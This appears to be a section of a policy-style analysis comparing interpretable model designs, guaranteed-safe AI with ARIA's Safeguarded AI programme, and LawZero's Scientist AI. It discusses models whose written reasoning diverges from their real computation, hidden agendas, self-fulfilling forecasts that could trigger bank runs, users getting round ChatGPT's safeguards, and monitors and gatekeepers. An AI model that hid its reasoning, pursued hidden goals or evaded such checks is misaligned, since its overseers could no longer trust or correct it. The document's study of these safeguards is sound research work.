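Guide Labs, a start-up, has a much cheaper approach. Its language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights, and most of it is an ordinary neural network. By the time such a network is ready to choose a word, it has condensed everything it has worked out about the text into a long list of numbers, h. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add a "concept module" at this point, which splits the list into three parts:

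h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a weighted sum of about 33,000 concepts with understandable names, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". The unknown part, u, is a weighted sum of roughly 100,000 more concepts that the model learns during training without being given them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains how the company interprets these after training by looking at which words each one makes more likely. The residual, ε, is whatever is left.

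The network scores each possible word by multiplying h by that word's own list of weights, w, and adding up the products. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score = k·w + u·w + ε·w

A user can see exactly how many points the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score for "olive". To make this possible, Guide Labs built software that labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments of training text with concepts.

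The module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's weights and would make up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model's, because the list of concepts stays the same as the network grows. Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that interpretability carries a small penalty that does not increase with scale. On their measures, the larger models were also more interpretable, recognising concepts more accurately and relying less on the residual.

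The evidence for a fixed overhead is weaker than the evidence for a small module. The module accounts for 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest models, which raises their error and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Taken literally, the fitted curves suggest that the interpretable version of a standard language model would eventually have a lower error than the opaque one, with a floor of 1.19 rather than 1.86. The margins of error are wide, and Madsen and colleagues warn that the curves are probably too steep. Steerling, the largest model they trained, did slightly worse than the curves predicted.

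They also compare Steerling with open models of similar size. "Base" models have only learned to predict text, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions. Each score is an average over seven tests for base models and six for instruct models.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
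| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scores about 11 per cent below the average of the others, which Guide Labs presents as competitive because their developers used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The instruct version scores 26 per cent below the average. Much of the shortfall could be due to Steerling's use of less computing power, its filling in of blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right, or the small amount of mathematics and code in its training text. The comparison does not include an otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without the concept module, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to interpretability.

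In one Guide Labs experiment, however, Madsen and colleagues removed the module's residual from a smaller model so that every score came entirely from concepts. The model lost so much capability that they put the residual back.

### What the concepts explain

Soon after Steerling's release, a user of the forum LessWrong objected in a post, *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. The objection has some force because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave over, so the three parts always add up to the h that the network had already computed. If the module identified the wrong concepts, ε would make up the difference and the model would output the same words.

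Guide Labs tries to prevent this by randomly removing some of the residual during training, so that the network learns to work without it. When the company released the model, it reported in *Steerling-8B* that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each word came from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues report 89 per cent for the instruct version. However, both figures include the 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, so they do not show how much of an answer comes from concepts that people named.

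A more direct test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes. Madsen and colleagues tried this near the end of the main training run, with mixed success. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. They then trained the model to respond to strengthened concepts. On scales from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality of the writing from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this extra training, asking for the concept in a prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. So strengthening a concept can change what the model writes, but the writing scored lower for quality than it did with prompting. Because Guide Labs taught the model to respond this way, the result does not show that the same concepts were driving its answers before anyone intervened.

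The concept labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The label would mislead anyone checking for bias, even though the concept's effect on the score would be exact. They call this "concept leakage" and designed parts of the training to limit it. Yet their measure of overlap between the known and unknown concepts nearly doubled when they trained the model to follow instructions, which suggests that the two are hard to keep separate.

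Even perfect labels would leave most of the network unexplained. The module shows which concepts are in h, but the billions of weights that produced h are as hard to follow as in any other model. A user might learn that the concept "legal advice" raised a sentence's score, but not why the network put that concept in h. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the entire model is understandable. A user can check the last step of the computation, but not the rest of the insides or the model's goals.

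Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the findings, since its team wrote the scaling paper and its business depends on the approach. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), promotes the approach as a new paradigm for AI. The scaling paper reports failures in some detail, including the concepts that did not respond. But an independent group would need to train matched models at a larger scale before a project could rely on the claim that the penalty is small and fixed.

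Other interpretable designs are less developed. PRISM, for example, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples, so a user can see which examples a prediction resembles. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM and related models as substantially smaller than Steerling.

### Explaining an ordinary network afterwards

A project could also keep the ordinary network and put its effort into interpreting it after training. This avoids any loss of capability, and the tools are getting cheaper. Researchers have usually started by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find features like those in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits directly through the neurons. They found that training a second network may be unnecessary, because individual neurons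 give an equally sparse description of what the model is doing. This fits Cammarata's estimate that most neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which sparse autoencoders that started from different random numbers found different features in the same model, and random versions did as well as fully trained ones on some tests. If two runs produce different lists of the concepts a model uses, neither is a safe basis for certifying the model.

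Finding meaningful parts also does not explain how they work together. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes "interference weights", which are accidental connections between concepts caused by superposition. These connections do nothing useful, or do harm, but look to researchers like part of the mechanism. If researchers could identify and remove them, they might recover a sparse, readable network from a dense one without training a sparse one from scratch.

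In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to extract circuits from dense models with fewer resources than current methods, which require either an extra network or a new sparse model. OpenAI researchers have trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest building a sparse model like this only for important behaviour such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does.

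A project would not need freedom from rivals to use these methods, since the companies developing them are in the middle of a race.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

The form of interpretability that requires the least extra work is the written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, that most leading models already produce before an answer. A developer needs a way to monitor this text, but no new architecture or labelled concepts.

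Ordinary training does not require a model's written reasoning to match the computation behind its answer. Madsen and colleagues cite a series of studies from 2023 to 2025 showing that a model can write a convincing argument and reach its answer for quite different reasons. Harmless-looking text therefore does not prove that the computation was harmless. The text is still useful evidence, because a monitor can catch a model that writes down a plan to deceive its user.

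Reading a model's reasoning also works only as long as the model needs to write it down, and Lindsey noted that the newest Claude model needs to do this less than earlier ones did. A developer could try to keep the reasoning readable by favouring models that depend on writing it down, even if they were slower or slightly less capable.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable would require a much smaller sacrifice than adopting a new design, but the benefit would be smaller too. Suppose readable reasoning lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent, with no delay and no switching cost. By the earlier inequality, the project would accept losing about 2 per cent of the model's usefulness to keep its reasoning readable. A company in a close race might refuse even that loss if it were enough to drive customers away. Removing rivals could therefore have more effect on whether developers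 keep reasoning readable than on whether they adopt an entirely new kind of network.

### How large a penalty would make rivals matter

The inequality roughly shows when competition would decide the choice of design. In the earlier example, a project with a 15 per cent yearly chance of losing to a rival would wait 5 months, and the same project without rivals would wait 1.7 years. If we again assume that computing power quadruples every year, and that a project waits until it has enough, the project with rivals would accept an interpretable design that needs up to 1.8 times as much computing power as the opaque one, while the project without rivals would accept one that needs up to about 11 times as much.

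Competition would affect the choice only for designs whose cost falls between those limits. OpenAI's sparse models, which are 100 to 1,000 times as expensive as ordinary models, are so far above the limits that a monopolist would reject them too, unless it gave catastrophe much more weight. If Steerling's concept module costs as little as Guide Labs calculates, it is well below both limits, and companies could adopt it without falling far behind their rivals. Something other than competition would then have to explain why the leading companies haven't adopted it. They may doubt that concept labels reveal enough to be worth the trouble, or that the cost would stay low in a frontier model. They have also had little time, since the scaling paper appeared only in August 2026.

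If interpretability causes most of Steerling's shortfall, an interpretable model could need several times the computing power of an ordinary one to perform as well, and the absence of rivals would matter a good deal. Steerling beats LLaMA2 7B, which used more computing power, but LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and better training text since then may explain the difference. Training matched models with and without the module, at Steerling's size or larger, would show how much of the shortfall the module causes, for a small fraction of what a frontier model costs.

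A lone project would have the time to run that experiment and the resources to build the fully interpretable GPT-3-level model that Gao wants. But it would not have to change its main design as a result. It could use what it learned to explain its opaque models better and keep building them.

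## Guaranteed-safe AI and Britain's attempt to build it

A project that keeps building opaque models could also block every output that fails a safety check. Guaranteed-safe AI is based on this idea and requires a system's outputs to carry a checkable proof or bound showing that they meet a stated safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped several earlier proposals of this kind under that name. Yoshua Bengio, one of its 17 authors, also has a separate proposal called Scientist AI.

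They object that tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users still got around its safeguards within a day. They compare this with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Engineers later understood the theory better and brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

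### A power grid as an example

Guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, whose frequency should stay close to 50 hertz. The frequency falls when customers use more power than the stations supply, and rises when they use less. In a much simplified version with invented numbers, let x be the distance from 50 hertz. The world model is that, every second,

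next x = x + u + w

where u is the change caused by the AI's commands to power stations and w is the change caused by everything else. The model assumes that w is never more than 0.1 in either direction. The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier lets a command through only if x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4. Since w can add at most 0.1, the frequency will still be within its limits a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so the grid stays safe indefinitely if an acceptable command is always available, which the project would also have to prove.

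This argument does not depend on how the AI chose u. The AI could be a neural network with billions of weights that nobody can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee would still hold. People can check the AI's outputs, but not its internal workings or goals. The verifier would reject a dangerous command whether it came from a mistake or from a harmful goal.

Alternatively, the project could prove in advance that the network will always choose acceptable commands. This is harder, because the proof has to cover the network's response to every possible state of the grid. Ammann suggests using certificates in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British programme of that name. One kind of certificate is a formula that measures how disturbed the grid is. If its value always falls while the network is in control, the grid must settle down. Finding such a formula is difficult,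 but checking it is much easier, so an AI can do the search and a small trusted program can do the checking.

People still need to be able to read the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than reading the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They also expect a project to reuse its specifications and tools for each new model, which would spread the work of making them over many models. The project would also keep its neural networks, so the switching cost k in the earlier inequality could be small. The loss of usefulness, c, may be larger, because the AI can act only where someone has written an adequate world model and specification.

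### Whether the guarantee would hold

The specification is only as good as its writers' foresight. The specification above would allow the grid AI to keep the frequency steady by cutting off a whole city. Engineers would think of that case, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become harder to write as tasks become more open-ended. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with advice. A simpler measure might work until an AI started optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

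Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety require formalising the desired behaviour in some way, and that AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. But a company can train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers without defining harm. This gives less certainty but covers far more situations, so the need for a specification puts guaranteed-safe AI at a disadvantage for general-purpose systems. That need is a smaller problem for narrow requirements, such as preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens.

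Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. They argue that a written specification gives regulators and the public something definite to challenge. A state project that kept its specification secret would lose that benefit.

Even a good specification is no use if the world model is wrong. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For the grid, with a one-in-a-million chance of error each second, that lower bound would be about 92 per cent for a day and almost zero for a year. The proof would then give no reason to expect the grid to stay safe for a year, though it might well do so.

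People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting it. The grid model does this with w, which covers anything customers do if its effect is small enough. But a wider range leaves the AI less freedom. If w could reach 0.5, the verifier would accept only commands that set a target of exactly 50 hertz, and if w could exceed 0.5, it would accept none.

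Dalrymple and colleagues make two broader replies. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. The second is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But an accurate model inside an opaque network would not help people who need one they can read.

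If two large power stations failed at once, w might be −0.3, and the proof would not apply. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler, trustworthy backup when the two diverge. The backup is needed because someone or something has to keep running the grid if the AI is switched off. The monitor also has to react in time. If the last approved command had aimed for −0.4, the frequency would already be at −0.7 when the monitor detected the failure.

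### ARIA's original plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a system of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) committed £59 million over four years and compared the assurance the agency wanted to that of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. One of its main examples was the power grid. Britain had spent £7 billion on balancing the grid in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

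One part of the programme was to develop the mathematics and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA offered £3.5 million for the mathematics, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another £14.2 million for the software. A second part was to apply the results, and nine British teams received funding to work on safety guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

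The machine-learning phase came between these and was worth £18 million, or about 31 per cent of the budget. According to the archived funding calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the money was to go to a single non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. Up to five teams first got three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Ammann describes the £18 million as money for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular job. So even the original plan relied on opaque networks, with proofs to check their work.

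ARIA sold nothing and got its money from the government, so it had no market rival. The programme is therefore a very small test of what a public funder does without commercial pressure of its own. The programme's whole budget was less than a thousandth of what major AI companies have announced for data centres.

### Why the programme changed course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would "come online soon by default". He had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. He mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once, and the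 chief executive agreed.

ARIA later dropped its planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy networks. It explains on its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than an all-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says the progress of commercial AI proved this assumption wrong.

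Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and, in her May 2026 thesis, moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She also replaced the programme's larger aim, which was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects that will use AI to prove that important software and hardware are secure. One aims to contain AI agents and another to protect code on millions of Android devices.

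### What AI-written proofs now cover

Dalrymple's forecast about commercial models came true within a year. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to make it fail.

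This kind of testing can try only some inputs, so Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the software would not crash on any input the specifications covered. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, the proofs cover 239 entry points, where other programs call a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found bugs that testing had missed for years, repaired the software and wrote new proofs. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

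The project has the same three parts as the grid example. Its world model describes the Linux operating system and a type of processor called RISC-V, its specification forbids crashes, and its verifier is Rocq. Claude's own workings remained opaque. It doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when a small, verified checker rejects every invalid proof, as Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction*.

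That reasoning applies only to the proofs. If an AI also writes the specification, as Claude did here, Rocq cannot check whether the specification describes what people want. For example, a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs hold only under their stated assumptions, and only for programs that do one thing at a time on that type of processor. Software that runs several tasks at once is harder to verify because the tasks can interfere with one another in a huge number of ways.

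Another Anthropic experiment suggests that much depends on the specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a search for 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Claude Mythos 5 found at most 11 when it had to work out the rules from the code. When researchers told it the rules, it found all 21 by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules, so AI is getting better at working them out. Some of that success may come from memory, though, since recent Claude models recalled most of the bugs disclosed before 2025.

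Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty when it verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Its AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof that the compiled program matched its specification, but the team spent most of its effort on the specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* points out that such a proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code added elsewhere in the app to copy people's messages.

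Software is also an unusually easy case for the world model, because engineers design processors to follow exact rules. A power grid is harder to model because it depends on the weather and on customers, which nobody designed. Like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, these proofs give no assurance about Claude itself, so they fall well short of a gatekeeper for a powerful general-purpose system.

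### Did the companies set the programme's path?

One reading is that commercial developers determined ARIA's change of course. Their progress ended the machine-learning phase, and their decisions about what to release undermined the plan for safer deployment. ARIA also hopes to influence their models. Dalrymple expects companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary test. On this reading, a public programme without market rivals still ended up building supporting tools for systems that others had designed.

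On a more favourable reading, ARIA sensibly left the companies to supply the capability and kept the checkable part for itself. This fits the cancellation of the machine-learning phase well. Guaranteed-safe AI never required a particular kind of AI, and a proof is equally valid whether it comes from a non-profit's model or Anthropic's. ARIA could hardly have matched commercial models with £18 million, and the October proofs suggest it would have paid for something it could soon get elsewhere. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann tells applicants to use whatever AI they can get.

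But ARIA gave up on a consensus for gatekeepers because it could not control how companies deployed AI and events were moving too quickly for it to persuade governments to act, not because it could buy capability elsewhere. The speed of events was also part of the reason it moved to cybersecurity. Dalrymple said that the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and that results come faster in information technology. The companies' pace therefore explains ARIA's choice of what to prove better than the favourable reading does, although that reading does explain how ARIA now gets its proofs written.

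Relying on the most advanced models also carries a risk. Ammann lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If a model behaved badly, a proof checker would catch a false proof it wrote, but people would have to catch a subtle flaw in a specification it drafted.

The companies have commercial reasons to develop verification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes several start-ups that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI to verify software, including one co-founded by Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal. Customers will pay for secure software, and AI that can break into computer systems has made such software more valuable. Competition therefore seems compatible with checking outputs, at least where a customer benefits directly and the specification is manageable. But it has not led companies to put their most powerful general-purpose models behind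 a gatekeeper.

### A programme with no companies to buy from

Without commercial AI, ARIA would have had to find another source of proofs. People can write them, but slowly. Ammann estimates that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The American military research agency DARPA nevertheless paid for such work on a small scale. From 2012 to 2017, it funded verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA. The programme shows that a public body can choose software people can check and get it built, but the software was conventional code, not a capable AI.

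A programme with more time and money could have trained an AI solely to prove theorems, using a method Dalrymple and colleagues outline. One model translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language, a second tries to prove the translated statements, and a checker confirms which proofs work. Both models then train on the successes, and the cycle repeats. The AI would interact only with the checker and would learn little about the world outside mathematics and computer science, which would limit its ability to seek power, though its internal workings would be as opaque as any other neural network's.

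Even this plan begins by using a fairly advanced general language model to organise and translate the literature. A programme with no companies to buy from would have to build that model first, and the easiest known way is to train a large opaque network. The programme would be free to keep the model inside the laboratory and release only proofs and verified software.

The programme would also have had more reason to continue with the power grid and other physical systems, since it would not have been under pressure from new commercial models to produce results more quickly. And if it controlled the only powerful AI, it could make a gatekeeper a condition of using that AI instead of trying to persuade others to adopt one. Its leaders would then have to accept an AI that could do only what someone had managed to specify, even when a more useful, unrestricted version was ready.

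## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

A verifier can make an AI's goals matter less, but only for tasks that someone has managed to specify. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system without goals. It would answer questions about the world, including what would probably follow from an action, without preferring one outcome to another. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and present it as an alternative to the agents that leading companies are building.

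In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop the idea. In July 2026 its team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### Theories and probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

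The world model favours theories that are short and fit the data well:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, so it has to make the data 1,024 times as probable to reach equal weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against any theory with a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take extra bits without helping to explain the data.

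The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose one theory, with a weight of 20 per cent, implies that a new drug damages the liver in half of patients. Another, with a weight of 80 per cent, implies that it does so in 1 per cent. The estimated risk to a patient is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1 per cent, which could be a dangerous mistake.

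Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three "pillars of agency" to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but it would have no goals and could do nothing except output probabilities. Each well-posed question has only one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also start afresh with every question, which would prevent it from carrying a plan from one to the next.

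### What people could read

People could read the theories, because they are statements about causes and effects in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A user could ask for the reasons behind any statement, and then for the reasons behind those. But the networks that generate the theories and estimate the probabilities would be as opaque as other neural networks.

This could leave much unexplained, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't explain why a strong program chose a move. Bengio and colleagues accept that the inference machine's quick answers will generally be uninterpretable. They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the laws of flowing water but relies in daily life on intuitions that are hard to put into words.

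LawZero's *Research* page now describes the design as a generator whose output is checked by a neutral estimator. In the safety case, an "Explainer" network proposes statements relevant to a question, and a "Predictor" network estimates the probability of each statement and combines these estimates into an answer. The explanation therefore contributes to the answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot's written reasoning may have little to do with its conclusion. But the Predictor can also answer without an explanation, and Bengio and colleagues concede that its network might contain knowledge that appears in no statement. A project that built Scientist AI could check the system's arguments and would have some reason to think it had no goals, but could not interpret its internal computations.

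### Claims and facts

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they learn to imitate people who lie, flatter and pursue goals. To avoid this, the safety case requires software that sorts the training data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, computed results and proven statements count as facts. The software records almost everything else as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time.

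For example, the Flat Earth Society has claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The system would learn, as a fact, that the society said so in 2025. When explaining why someone made the claim, the Explainer must separately consider whether it is true, because the person could also be mistaken or lying.

Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor true explanations where the evidence supports them, because one fact can explain many records. If a compound lowers blood pressure, for example, that fact explains trial results, textbook passages and patients' reports in several languages. But most subjects have many claims and few direct measurements, so the system might come to treat "X is true" as if it meant "people say X". The safety case gives reasons to doubt that this would happen but doesn't prove that it wouldn't. It proposes tests with pairs of questions that differ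 only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. It also sets requirements for the sorting software but doesn't supply a finished version.

Whoever runs that software would have a great deal of power. If a ministry labelled its own statements as facts, the system would treat them as settled and reason from them. The safety case assumes that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and a state project would have to guarantee this in some other way.

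### A forecast that makes itself true

Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world, because people act on its answers. Under the safety case, therefore, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor based on the consequences of its answers.

Suppose, for example, that a system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with a probability of 10 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability rises to 99 per cent. Either forecast is correct once the system has published it.

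Suppose the developer trains the system on the results, with the usual penalty of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When a forecast p matches the real chance of failure, the average penalty is p(1−p), which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the alarming one. Training would push the system towards causing bank runs, because the outcome is easier to predict during a panic than in an ordinary week.

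Under the rule in the safety case, the system trains on a fixed set of past records instead. Suppose these cover 1,000 similar banks, 100 of which failed, at a time when nobody published forecasts, so the system cannot change what happened to them. A forecast of 10 per cent for each bank has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, as before. A forecast of 99 per cent now has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88. This is nearly ten times the penalty for the 10 per cent forecast, whereas before it was one ninth.

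The system could still learn from past data that alarming forecasts cause bank runs, and tell people so if they asked. Bengio and colleagues have separate software choose which of the two self-fulfilling forecasts to publish, using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

The rule also restricts how a developer chooses between finished versions. If a company released ten versions and kept the one with the best record, a version whose predictions caused bank runs would win, even if all ten had trained only on old data. The safety case rules out choosing a version this way, although a new training run may include later events in its data as ordinary records. Companies would find this restriction awkward, since they normally improve a product by watching how well it does with customers.

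### Why serious harm would take many errors

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. As a further protection, a guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm that people have defined, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor could cause harm that takes many steps only if it underestimated the danger again and again, in ways that fit together.

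Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. They suppose that gradually driving 100 healthy users into severe illness would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of otherwise similar Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

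The main theorem is more general and does not assume independence:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the best estimates. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines long, but showing that R and C are small is difficult. Nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers cannot count the dangerous cases in a random sample, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

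R could be much larger than the chatbot example suggests, because one false belief can cause thousands of errors. If one in 1,000 otherwise similar Predictors underestimated the harm of long conversations with a chatbot, and that belief caused all 10,000 wrong judgements, R would be at least one in 1,000. The safety case requires training to include enough questions about safety to penalise such a belief. This should help if the data contain evidence against the belief. If they don't, the Predictor has made an honest mistake, which the safety case does not cover.

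It also leaves out deliberate misuse, attacks through deceptive questions, interactions between Predictors, and agents that use a Predictor as a component. As with guaranteed-safe AI, people must first define the harm they want to prevent.

### Whether safety costs accuracy

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary of the safety case, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, where accuracy means closeness to the best estimate that the data allow. In that sense the conclusion is plausible, at least for the risk of hidden goals. A Predictor that always gave the best estimate could not also be distorting its answers to serve a hidden goal, so training that improves accuracy also leaves less room for deception.

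The bank example does contain a trade-off if accuracy has its everyday meaning. The system that causes a panic will be right 99 per cent of the time, while the safe system's bank will survive only 90 per cent of the time. Few people would regret losing that kind of accuracy, but a developer that judged systems only by how often they were right would choose the one that causes a panic.

Safety can also make a system less useful. Suppose Scientist AI monitors an agent that takes 200 steps to finish a task, and blocks one in every 100 harmless steps. Only 13 per cent of tasks would run without interruption. If it blocked one in every 10,000, 98 per cent would. A more accurate monitor therefore makes safety less disruptive, which supports LawZero's argument. But with any particular monitor, the owner still has to choose between blocking more harmless steps and letting more harmful ones through.

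It is also uncertain whether Scientist AI could match ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle recover everything a language model learns, using the same data, computing power and type of network. Testing this fairly would require training both kinds of system with the same resources and comparing them, which neither the design paper nor the safety case does. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed methods for generating theories only in narrow fields where the theories were short.

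### Why companies build agents instead

Even if Scientist AI would be safer and just as accurate, competing companies may still prefer agents. Bengio told Fortune that most leading laboratories stay with agents because of the prospect of immediate profit and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Another account of the interview, HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, lists what companies want agents to do, such as write code, book flights, negotiate with other programs and replace workers. A company could use a predictor to find out which repair to its software would probably work, but it would still have to pay someone to make the repair.

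This explanation depends on the demand for automated work, which would continue without competition. A monopoly could sell the same work, and a government could use it to run public services more cheaply. Bengio and colleagues also blame rivalry between companies and between countries, which they think favours more autonomous systems. A project without competitors would not face that pressure, but it would still have the original reason to build agents.

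Critics can also argue that agents learn better, because an agent can run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one, or practise a task until it succeeds. A predictor trained on fixed records depends on what other people chose to observe. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate software could search databases and run tools for the Predictor, under rules that people can inspect. The 2025 design also includes a way to find the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could then run those experiments.

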